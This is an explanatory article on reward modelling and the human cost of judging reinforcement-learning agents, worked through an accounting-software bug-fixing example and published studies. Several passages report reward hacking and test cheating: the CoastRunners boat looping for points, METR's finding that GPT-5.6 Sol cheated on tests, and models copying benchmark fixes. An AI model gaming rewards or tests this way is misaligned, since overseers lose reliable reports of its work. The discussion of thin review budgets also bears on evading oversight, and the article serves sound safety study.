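# Reward modelling and the cost of human oversight in reinforcement learning

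## What is the oversight cost problem?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward that grades what it did, and adjusts itself so that later actions earn higher rewards. In a video game, the reward is easy to supply because the game keeps score. Most useful work has no score, so a person has to judge the result.

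The oversight cost of a system is the human time, money and delay needed to judge its behaviour at a given quality. The oversight cost problem is that training needs a reward for a very large number of attempts, but people can judge only a few of them well. In reward modelling, which is one response, people judge a small share of the attempts, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and its predictions serve as the reward for the rest.

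### An agent that fixes bugs

A company that sells accounting software might want a language model to fix the bugs its customers report. For example, the invoice export might crash whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe. The model receives the bug report and a copy of the company's code. It opens files, runs the program, edits a few lines and runs it again. The resulting changes to the code are its proposed fix, called a patch, which an engineer at the company can read and judge.

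The model is the agent. The environment is everything it acts on, including the copy of the code and the command line. At each step the agent takes an action, such as a command, and receives an observation, such as the error message that the command printed. The policy is the rule for choosing the next action, which gives a probability to each possible action based on the history of actions and observations so far. Here the policy is the neural network, and training changes its parameters. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, from bug report to finished patch.

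A reward function assigns a number to what the agent does. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes the average reward R(τ) over the trajectories τ that π produces. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe training as a three-stage loop in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, an account of the training infrastructure at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The current model attempts the tasks, the training software scores each trajectory, and the learning algorithm updates the model from the trajectories and their scores.

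For code, the score often comes from tests, which are small programs that check whether other programs behave correctly. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at Amazon. Once the agent stops, the training software extracts the patch and applies it in a second sandbox (an isolated environment where code can run without affecting anything else). It then runs the tests there and uses the outcome as the reward. A reward that a program computes in this way is called a verifiable reward, and it takes no human time per attempt.

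The company, however, wants more than passing tests. It wants the crash gone, no new security hole, and code that the next programmer can follow. The true objective is the judgment the engineer would reach if she had an afternoon to review the patch and all the information she needed. The tests are a proxy reward, a more easily obtained signal that training uses in place of the true objective. The two can differ in obvious ways. Yan and colleagues checked their tasks and found two in which an empty patch passed the tests, so an agent that did nothing would have earned full reward. A reward model is another kind of proxy, which learns from the engineer's past judgments to predict what she would think of a patch she has not read.

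The engineer cannot read every patch herself. Amazon's service created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks, or about 26,000 per run. An attempt normally uses one sandbox for the work and another for the grading, so the number of attempts was perhaps around half that. One unit of DeepSeek's system serves about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, although that total includes evaluation and other work as well as training. If the accounting company's run takes 10,000 attempts and each patch takes half an hour to judge, the engineer would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, to review a single run. The policy would also keep changing while she read, so her verdicts on last month's patches would no longer describe how the agent behaves.

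### A true objective that is too expensive to consult

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda, gives the standard statement of the problem. It describes five practical problems that could lead a machine learning system to cause accidents. Two arise because the designer has written down the wrong objective, and two arise during learning even when the objective is right. The remaining problem, called scalable oversight, arises when the designer has the right objective, or at least a way of evaluating it, but evaluating it often is too expensive.

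Amodei and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans an office. It should throw away stray candy wrappers but set aside stray phones. Asking people whether they have lost anything would settle most doubtful cases, but the robot cannot keep asking. Its designers care about how satisfied a user would be after inspecting the office for several hours, but nobody will spend those hours on every training example. Training therefore has to rely on signals that are easier to collect, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible. Amodei and colleagues point out that these signals make other failures worse. A user who inspected the office thoroughly would penalize the robot for breaking a vase or pushing a mess under the rug, but a check for visible dirt would miss both.

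They proposed studying the problem as *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. The agent is judged on its performance in every episode (one complete attempt), but it receives its reward on only a small fraction of the episodes or of the time steps within them. In the notation above, the agent produces N trajectories, and R(τ) is known for only n of them, with n much smaller than N. The aim is still a policy with a high average R(τ) over all its trajectories.

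There are two main ways to choose the n trajectories. In the random setting, the engineer reviews one patch in a hundred, chosen at random. In the active setting, the agent requests rewards where it would learn the most from them, so the engineer might review an unfamiliar kind of fix instead of yet another apostrophe correction. Amodei and colleagues thought the active setting was more interesting. An active learner has to limit both its requests and its total training time.

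The baseline is to discard the unjudged episodes and apply ordinary reinforcement learning to the rest. This works in principle but is generally very slow. A good method would use the unjudged episodes to learn almost as quickly and robustly as if someone had judged every episode. This is possible because unjudged episodes still show how the environment responds to actions and contain signals that tend to correlate with the reward.

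Much of the work is therefore finding those signals and learning when to trust them. In the office, a robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts a detailed human evaluation fairly well, and later that a check for visible dirt takes less effort and is still useful. The bug-fixing agent also has several signals: the afternoon's review takes the most effort, a quick glance by the engineer takes less, and the tests take the least. The tests may be a good guide to whether a crash is fixed but a poor guide to whether the code is readable.

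The agenda listed several ways to use the unjudged episodes. The one closest to reward modelling is to train a predictor of the reward and use its estimates for those episodes, giving less weight to uncertain estimates. The predictor can also help choose which episodes to have judged next. Other methods use the unjudged episodes only to learn how the environment behaves.

Two further proposals change what people supply. In *distant supervision*, people give general hints instead of judging each case. The engineer might state that patches that delete tests are usually bad, and software would apply that rule to thousands of patches. In *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, a top-level agent makes a few large decisions and delegates the details to sub-agents. It also rewards the sub-agents, so people have far fewer decisions to judge.

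Amodei and colleagues also hoped that occasional thorough judgments would make agents more open. An agent that uses the user's reaction as a guide to its real reward would do better not to hide a mess under the rug, because hiding it breaks the link between the two. They state that the thorough judgments can be rare but must be reliable. If the inspector never checks under the rug, the agent benefits from hiding the mess.

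### Short of time or short of understanding

That condition fails when the person judging the work doesn't understand it well enough to judge it correctly. Suppose the agent rewrites the part of the accounting program that encrypts customers' bank details, and the new version has a flaw that nobody at the company would find in a year of looking. The company is short of time to review the apostrophe patches, but more time would not help here because nobody there understands encryption well enough to find the flaw. A reward model would not help either, since it would learn the reviewers' mistakes.

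Researchers use "scalable oversight" for both shortages. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, which is a shortage of understanding. This newer sense has since influenced how people read the 2016 agenda. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites the agenda for the question of how to supervise systems whose capabilities may exceed the evaluator's, although the agenda's own section on scalable oversight is about expense. *READY or Not* (2026), which is about deploying AI agents in companies, instead credits the scalable oversight literature with the idea that supervision is a costly resource with a budget.

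In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris (2024), of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that the shortage of human time deserves more attention. He wrote that people who discuss scalable oversight usually picture a very powerful AI whose actions have properties too subtle for any human to grasp. He accepted that this is part of the problem, but thought a more central problem was that AIs take many actions, and people could understand any one of them given enough time but cannot spend that long on each. On this view, oversight techniques should deliver better judgment for the same human effort, or the same judgment for less.

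His argument starts from the premise that a project overseeing many actions can spend only a tiny part of its total human labour on each one. If the accounting company sets aside 1,000 engineer-hours for 10,000 patches, each patch gets six minutes. A backdoor (a hidden way into the program) that takes two days to find will get through review, even though the engineer could find it with enough time.

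Shlegeris expects much of the risk from AI to come from early transformative models that are not much smarter than people. He thought it implausible that a project would miss a dangerous action by such a model if it spent its entire budget examining that action, but very plausible that it would miss the action if it spent only its usual budget per action. He agreed that this distinction disappears for arbitrarily subtle actions, because it makes no practical difference whether a check would cost more than the project has or would fail however much the project spent.

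One reader of the post asked what it would mean to understand a single action, such as one left turn in a maze. Someone replied with an example much like the accounting company's, in which an AI fixes a bug and submits the change for review. To rate the change and check it for harm, the reviewer has to know what it was for, the relevant parts of the code and the tests that the AI added. She does not need to know the best possible fix.

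Shlegeris distinguishes throughput, the number of judgments that a fixed budget buys at a given quality, from latency, the delay before each judgment arrives. Fifty contractors who return every verdict after a week would give the accounting company high throughput but poor latency. Late judgments leave an agent idle when it needs approval before a risky action, and they make training on online feedback, meaning judgments of the agent's current behaviour, less effective. If larger models learn more from each reward, developers may do best to buy far fewer judgments than they do now and spend much more on each.

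This argument rests on plausibility and depends on the forecast about early models. Someone who expects AI systems to move quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it has less reason to prioritize the shortage of time. Two years later, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) agreed with Shlegeris in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, arguing that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it. They cite reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They also counted code and review comments in leading open-source AI projects, and found that the amount of code rose while human review comments per line fell. This fall is what one would expect if reviewers had run short of reading time, though it does not prove that they missed anything.

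Bodkin and colleagues also draw on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation weakens the skills people need to oversee it. On that view, a shortage of time can lead to a shortage of skill. An engineer who has had six minutes to review each patch for a year no longer knows the code well, and may be unable to judge a patch that she could once have judged in an hour.

### Why a solution has to be economical

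*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), written mostly at DeepMind, set out the research agenda that gave reward modelling its present shape. Its goal is to create agents that behave as their users intend, and it treats cost as a condition of success by requiring a solution to be economical as well as scalable and pragmatic.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" calls a method scalable if it keeps working as agents improve, up to and beyond human performance in a wide range of fields. A method that fails at that point is a stopgap, and it fails when its users need it most. The paper calls a method pragmatic if it lets people say with confidence that new systems are better aligned than current ones, even if it doesn't solve every safety problem or earn complete trust. It compares this with physics, where researchers have not unified gravity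 with the other forces but know enough to put people on the moon.

The economical requirement is that an aligned agent should cost no more to train and perform no worse than an agent trained another way, because any disadvantage gives companies a reason to choose the other method. Suppose the accounting company could train on tests alone at a tenth of the price and release its product six months earlier. It would be under pressure to do so even if its engineers knew what the tests missed, and a less scrupulous competitor might do it anyway. A method that works but costs too much would then protect only the customers of companies willing to pay for it.

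Leike and colleagues give several reasons why reward modelling could meet this requirement. First, the user does not have to give feedback on every interaction between agent and environment. They call that much feedback impractical because reinforcement learning needs so much experience; when they wrote, learning one Atari game could take weeks of real time. Second, the reward model is separate from the agent, so developers can substitute a more capable agent when one appears. Third, the user judges only outcomes. The engineer says whether the patch is good, and the learning algorithm determines which of the agent's two hundred commands made it good.

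The authors base their case for reward modelling on two stated assumptions: that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They do not claim that the approach will succeed, and they leave open whether a realistic budget buys enough feedback for an accurate reward model. For work that people cannot evaluate unaided, they propose using previously trained agents to help. An alternative to reward modelling is a reward function that a programmer writes by hand, which costs almost nothing per attempt once it exists.

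## Why is it hard to write the goal down as a reward?

A reward function written by hand is usually a short program. The programmer picks the things that matter, such as distance covered or collisions, and gives each one a weight. The program then adds up the weighted values as the agent acts. If people could write down what they want accurately, most of the cost of human oversight would disappear.

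### Why games are the easy case

Games come with a score or a winner, but most other work does not. Leike and colleagues give the examples of answering emails and running a business, where the objective exists only in the user's intentions and is understood implicitly. The engineer at the accounting company would reject a patch that stopped the crash by deleting the apostrophe from every customer's name, but she would probably not think to forbid such a patch until she saw one.

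Even a game's score can differ from its goal. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. Clark and Amodei assumed the points would reflect the goal of finishing. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

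Researchers call this reward hacking, which means gaining reward through a flaw in the reward instead of the intended behaviour. Rewards learned from human judgments have such flaws too. In CoastRunners, the flaw was that the score left out finishing the race. An outcome that the reward leaves out has a weight of zero, so training favours even a small gain in something that counts, however much of that outcome is lost. A self-driving car rewarded only for progress would learn to brake and accelerate as hard as its progress required, regardless of the effect on its passengers.

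Even a designer who listed every outcome would still have to decide how much weight to give each one, and people disagree about the weights. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists passengers, pedestrians, nearby residents, manufacturers and regulators among those with an interest in how a car drives. The right balance between their interests may differ from one region to the next. The accounting company faces a smaller conflict of the same kind, because the customer wants the export working by tonight and the programmer who inherits the code wants a careful rewrite.

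### What experts write

Knox and colleagues examined reward functions from 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading conferences and journals. They studied ten of the papers closely, usually in correspondence with the people who wrote them. One check compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would choose the parked car, so its total reward should be higher. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate both totals, seven gave the crash the higher one.

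A simple example shows how this happens. Suppose a car earns 10 points per kilometre on a 10-kilometre route and loses 20 points for a crash. A parked car earns 0, and a car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 20 = 30. Raising the penalty to 150 puts the crash at −100 and corrects the order, but the reward is still far too lenient. To see how lenient, Knox and colleagues look for the probability p of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

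G(parked) = p · G(arrival) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Here G is the total reward for a trip. With 100 points for arriving and a penalty of 100 for crashing, the equation becomes 0 = 100p − 100(1 − p), so p is one half. Under this reward, a car that crashes on 49% of its trips earns more on average than one that stays at home. To make driving worthwhile only for a car that crashes less than once in 100,000 kilometres, the crash penalty would have to be a million points.

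Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver and still be acceptable. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine reward functions came from a racing video game, where real safety standards do not apply, but the gap is too large to depend on either detail.

A designer might deliberately set a low penalty for crashing, because an untrained agent crashes constantly and a severe penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can instead start from a policy that already drives tolerably, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Both methods keep the definition of the goal separate from the help given to the agent while it learns.

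Most of the papers mixed the two. At least 13 of the 19 used reward shaping, adding rewards for behaviour that usually leads to success, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. These hints make learning faster, but they can change which behaviour earns the most reward. For example, a car that loses points for changing lanes can score higher by staying beside an erratic driver. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, but Knox and colleagues found no discussion of such a guarantee for any of the eight shaped rewards they studied closely.

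All eight research teams that described their design process had used trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained an agent, watched what it did and adjusted the reward's weights until they were satisfied. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

To study the effects of this habit, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people an hour to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its task is to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. They came from four American research universities and had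 all studied or used reinforcement learning. Most were doctoral students and only one had finished a doctorate, so "expert" here means trained in the subject, not necessarily experienced.

A correct reward was easy to write, with 1 point for each step without hunger and 0 for every other step, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants shaped their reward, and 53% submitted one whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards worked, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners.

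The usual cause was that participants ranked the four situations from best to worst and forgot that the agent adds up its rewards over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The ranking looks sensible, but the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. An agent that does this collects 0.3 on most steps, while an agent that walks to the food soon gets thirsty and loses a point on every step when it is both hungry and thirsty. In the recordings, 83% of participants reasoned by ranking situations, and 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

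Trial and error also tied rewards to the algorithm in use. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better under at least one standard algorithm. In an earlier computer test of 5,196 reward functions, Booth and colleagues found that rankings under different settings were barely correlated (0.04 to 0.12). A company that tunes a reward by hand may therefore have to tune it again when it changes its training method. The study covers a single toy task, but that task had only four numbers to choose and an agreed measure of success, so most real tasks leave more room for error.

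The layouts that broke these rewards fit an earlier account by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017). *Inverse Reward Design* argued that designers write a reward that works in the situations they picture, so it may mislead an agent in a new one. It proposed treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. The agent infers which objectives could have led someone to write that reward for that training environment, then plans cautiously where those objectives differ. Another approach is to test the reward before using it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how well a reward function matches a person's preferences over behaviour. Both approaches need information from people beyond the formula itself, or at least assumptions about how they wrote it.

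### Reward code from language models

Language models can now do much of the trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, describes the usual procedure. A model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions as Python code. The software trains a policy on each, evaluates the policies and keeps the best, and the model revises the code based on the results.

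According to the paper, rewards produced this way typically far surpass human-written ones. The paper compares six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote the code, and most searches trained 40 policies. REvolve did best overall, while the other five performed similarly to one another. The paper also tests 30 design choices, such as whether to show the model the environment's source code, and only four clearly helped. Combining a few simple choices produced a new method that beat all six.

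The search needs a way to tell good results from bad ones. In one round, a model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button with a robot arm. All eight ran without errors, but the policies they produced had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. Most of the methods choose between candidates using the benchmark's own score. Somebody had to write that score, so the difficulty of stating the goal moves from the reward to the score.

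Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained robots to see whether high scores meant good behaviour. Their ratings of task success had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark on simple arm tasks, but the correlation was 0.26 on humanoid robots. Nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, but the raters found all nine unnatural. A care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

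The study covers only robotic control, and its two raters helped build the system, so their judgments are weak evidence about human preferences. The researchers had stronger evidence that the scores themselves were at fault, a problem that better reward code cannot correct. They wrote two simple programs by hand, one that made the humanoid hop backwards and one that made it rock in place, and both earned rewards comparable to those of the trained policies.

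### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks need no list of weights because a program can check the result. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the program gives 1 if the agent's final answer matches and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs tests. Each problem in SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding problems, pairs a report from a real open-source project with the change that resolved it. Some tests fail on the original code and should pass after a correct fix. Others already pass and should still pass afterwards, which catches fixes that break something else. The agent does not see the tests, and it succeeds only if every test passes. SWE-bench exists to evaluate models, but a training run can use the same arrangement as a verifiable reward.

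Checking results automatically saves human work because people write the check once per problem instead of grading every attempt. If the accounting company has 100 bugs, an engineer spends an hour writing tests for each, and the agent makes 100 attempts at every bug, then 100 hours of work is enough to grade 10,000 attempts. Reading those attempts would take 5,000 hours. Often the checks already exist, since developers write tests for their own use and textbooks print answers. Checking only the result also lets the agent find a method that nobody had thought of, whereas a shaped reward pushes it towards the designer's idea of how to succeed.

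A program that checks an agent's work can reward only what it can compute. If it checks only the final number, an agent that reaches the right one through a faulty argument gets full reward. No simple test determines whether an email is tactful. A rubric, a written list of criteria, can make such work easier to score, but someone or something still has to judge each criterion. A pass-or-fail reward also gives little guidance early in training, because an agent that never solves a problem gets 0 every time and learns nothing about which attempts came close.

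Tests can misstate the goal even for ordinary bug fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems in which three experts had already screened each problem. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That rate does not describe the whole set, because the audit covered only these harder problems, but it means that at least 16% of the 500 are flawed.

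In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One imported a function called *get_annotation*, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. As a reward, such tests would penalize correct work and encourage the agent to guess what the original programmer did. Some models did not have to guess, since OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory.

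OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation a few months later. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that an automated review with a final human check found 200 of the benchmark's 731 problems broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little, so that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers identified this fault in 9.4% of the problems, and the automated review identified it in 4.1%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

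Both benchmarks are for evaluation, so these audits do not measure how many training problems have the same faults. A verifiable reward takes no human time per attempt, but checking that it rewards the right thing takes a lot. Experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems at least six times, which comes to at least 828 reviews.

An agent can also pass a test by cheating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than it had with any other public model run in the same test setup (METR, 2026). METR reports results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). METR usually counts an attempt that exploits a loophole as a failure, which put Sol's time horizon at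 about 11.3 hours. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400, as R&D World reported. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

A training run that rewards every passed test counts cheating as success, as the 270-hour figure does, unless its developers also build a way to detect it. METR had access to the model's reasoning to help it detect cheating, and its result still depended heavily on which cheating it found and how it counted those attempts. The result does not explain why Sol cheated.

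### Showing the goal instead of writing it

People can also demonstrate what they want. In imitation learning, the simplest version, a person performs the task many times and the policy learns to copy the person's actions. Clark and Amodei suggested this as a remedy for the boat race, since nearly all human players try to finish the course.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same demonstrations to work out the goal behind them. It searches for a reward function under which the person's behaviour earns at least as much as the alternatives, and then trains an agent on that reward. An agent that has learned why the player steers left at one bend may cope with a course the player never raced. However, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. A driver who keeps to the centre of the lane might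 care about safety or just like straight lines. Choosing between these explanations requires further assumptions, such as how often people make mistakes.

Both methods also need someone who can do the task. Leike and colleagues point out that a demonstrator has to know which actions lead to a good outcome, and that copying a demonstrator does not usually produce performance far above human level. They mention move 37 in one of the Go games played by the program AlphaGo, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. An agent that only copied human players would have been unlikely to make that move.

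People can often recognize good work that they cannot produce. The engineer might not know how to fix a rare fault in the way the accounting program stores its data, and so be unable to demonstrate a fix. But she could take a finished patch, run the export, read the changed lines and decide within half an hour whether to accept it.

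## What would it cost for people to judge everything an agent does?

Half an hour is affordable for one patch. The cost of judging every attempt in a training run depends on how many attempts there are:

total time = time per judgment × number of judgments

Suppose an agent makes 100,000 attempts, roughly as many as eight of the Amazon training runs described earlier. If a person can watch a short clip and tell within 4 seconds whether a simulated robot fell over, judging every attempt takes 400,000 seconds, or about 111 hours, which is under three weeks of work for one person. If each attempt is instead a patch that takes half an hour to review, the total is 50,000 hours. That is 25 years of work for one engineer at 2,000 hours a year, or $5 million at $100 an hour.

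| Time per judgment | Total hours | Working years | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 111 | 0.06 | $11,000 |
| 6 minutes | 10,000 | 5 | $1 million |
| 30 minutes | 50,000 | 25 | $5 million |
| 4 hours | 400,000 | 200 | $40 million |

In a hurried six-minute review, the engineer would miss a well-hidden backdoor. The engineer would need four hours to reach the verdict the accounting company really wants. The hourly rate is an assumption, and it is probably too high for the 4-second clips, which don't need an engineer.

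These figures are also based on one judgment per attempt, which may not be enough. Suppose each reviewer gives the wrong verdict, accept or reject, on 20% of patches, independently of the others. A majority vote of three reviewers is then wrong on 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of patches. Using three reviewers would roughly halve the company's errors but raise the cost from $5 million to $15 million. The company could get the same verdicts for less by asking two people about every patch and a third only when the two disagree. They would disagree on 32% of patches, so the average patch would need 2.32 judgments and the total cost would be $11.6 million. Extra votes don't correct mistakes that all the reviewers share, such as missing a flaw in encryption code that none of them understands.

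### A person watching an Atari agent

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) measured the human effort needed to watch everything an agent did during the first few hours of its training. They wanted the agent to learn an Atari game without ever causing an outcome they had defined as catastrophic. In Pong, a table-tennis game in which the player moves a paddle up and down, the catastrophe was letting the paddle get close to the bottom of the screen.

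A person watched each frame of the game, which was slowed down so that they could keep up. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The software recorded every frame, the agent's proposed action and whether the person had blocked it. The researchers then trained a classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate those decisions. It replaced the person and oversaw the agent for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at full speed.

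Saunders and colleagues write the human cost as

C = t_human × N_all

where t_human is the average time to process one observation and N_all is the number of observations. They then split the second term, because the Blocker has to see enough catastrophes to recognize them and most frames contain none:

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat

Here N_cat is the number of example catastrophes needed to train the Blocker, and ρ is the number of frames a person has to watch for each one. In Pong the person took 0.8 seconds per frame, saw a catastrophic action about once in 166 frames, and collected 120 examples. That comes to 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

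With 4.4 hours of human oversight, the Pong agent learned to play well without a single catastrophe. An agent playing Space Invaders also did this, where the catastrophe was shooting its own defensive barriers. The Pong Blocker also worked on several other agents, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, so a developer could use the same 4.4 hours of oversight for many training runs.

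The Blocker was less successful in the third game, Road Runner, where the agent was not supposed to die on the first level. It cut deaths from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000 but did not eliminate them. An earlier version of the Blocker had failed after 16 million frames, when the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for its pursuer to kill it. Dying at the right moment let it replay part of the easy first level and earn more points. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20. A few careless judgments had done a lot of damage because the Blocker applied what it learned from them to millions of frames.

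Oversight also had to continue after the agent had learned to avoid catastrophic actions. In a comparison, the researchers stopped blocking these actions after the first phase and only penalized them, and the agents kept causing catastrophes at a low rate. In Pong, this happened because an agent that had avoided the bottom of the screen for a long time forgot how bad it was and had to try it again.

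The person needed only 4.4 hours to teach the classifier that the paddle should stay away from the bottom of the screen, because the untrained agent kept moving it that way. After 200,000 frames the agent had mostly learned not to, and ρ rose from 166 to about 100,000. Had the person started with an agent that careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. Saunders and colleagues give this as 110 days, which assumes work around the clock. At 2,000 hours a year, it is 16 months of work.

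They also considered Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores rooms and can die by walking off a ledge. An agent of that period might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and they estimated that watching it would take a person at least a year. At the Pong rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, the watching would take about 22,000 hours, or 11 working years. They concluded that their implementation would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to more varied environments.

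The same arithmetic applies to rare faults in ordinary work. If one patch in 1,000 opens a security hole and a classifier needs 120 examples, the accounting company's engineers have to review 120,000 patches. At half an hour each, that takes 60,000 hours. As the agent improves and the faults become rarer, the engineers have to review more patches to find each example.

One remedy is to make the failures more common while people are watching. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) used the same cost formula for simulated robots that had to avoid an obstacle. They hid the penalty for collisions so that the agent would not quickly learn to avoid them, and started some attempts right next to the obstacle. Each judgment took about 0.1 seconds, and human oversight lasted about three hours for the simpler tasks and five for a four-legged walker. This works in a simulator, where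 a collision does no damage, but it is much less attractive for a real robot or a live payment system.

Saunders and colleagues suggested other ways to reduce human labour, including a classifier that learns from fewer examples and a system that calls the person only when the agent approaches an unfamiliar situation. The second idea depends on the system never missing a new kind of danger. They also pointed out that their scheme needs an environment slow enough for a person to intervene. Developers can slow down a game or a computer task, but the agent may then learn too slowly to be useful.

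### Judgments that take minutes or hours

The judgments in Pong were quick because Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment. The person had to recognize an immediate danger, which took no skill at the game. Judging why the agent lost a point would have been much harder, since the decisive mistake often came hundreds of frames earlier.

Even a short piece of work can take a long time to judge if the details matter. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators checked descriptions that an AI model had written of video clips. Each clip lasted about six seconds, but checking its description took about 15 minutes, or about 150 times as long. The annotators read what the model had written about the people and objects, the setting, the movement, the spatial layout and the camera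 work. They then wrote a critique of anything wrong or missing, and the model revised its description.

The spatial layout took five minutes per clip and the camera work took two. The model's drafts were also worst at describing spatial layout, partly because "left" can mean the left of the picture or the left-hand side of a person facing the camera. Untrained workers who wrote descriptions from scratch also took about 15 minutes. The model's drafts therefore saved no time in this comparison, although the finished descriptions were nearly four times as long and much more accurate.

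Annotators earned a base rate of $30 for ten videos, which at 15 minutes a video comes to $12 an hour before bonuses and deductions. A second person checked their work for $15 to $35 per ten videos, with higher rates for reviewers who had more mistakes to correct. This check added between 50% and 117% to the base pay. A model trained on the checked critiques could tell a corrected description from the original draft 89.8% of the time, compared with 73.1% for a model trained on unchecked critiques.

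The largest cost was training the annotators. A new annotator typically needed one and a half to three months of paid practice to reach 90% accuracy in tests. More than 600 people applied, about 20 progressed to checking descriptions, and about eight of those became reviewers. By comparison, checking 4,000 videos at 15 minutes each takes only 1,000 hours and $12,000 in base pay. Cen and colleagues say they stopped at about 4,000 videos mainly because of the cost of training.

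Adding repeat judgments and training to the basic formula gives

total cost = w × (N × k × t + m × T)

where w is hourly pay, N the number of attempts, k the number of judgments per attempt, t the hours per judgment, m the number of people judging and T the hours of paid training for each of them. The time until the last judgment arrives is T + (N × k × t) / m, in working hours, if everyone trains at once and then shares the work equally.

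Suppose the accounting company hires 100 reviewers for its 100,000 patches, has each patch judged once and trains every reviewer for two months, or 333 hours. Training adds $3.3 million to the $5 million for judging. Each reviewer then spends 500 hours reading patches, so the judging finishes about five months after the training began. With 500 reviewers, the reading would take only two and a half weeks, but training them would cost $16.7 million, more than three times as much as the judging. Engineers who already know the code would need less training, but there may not be 500 of them.

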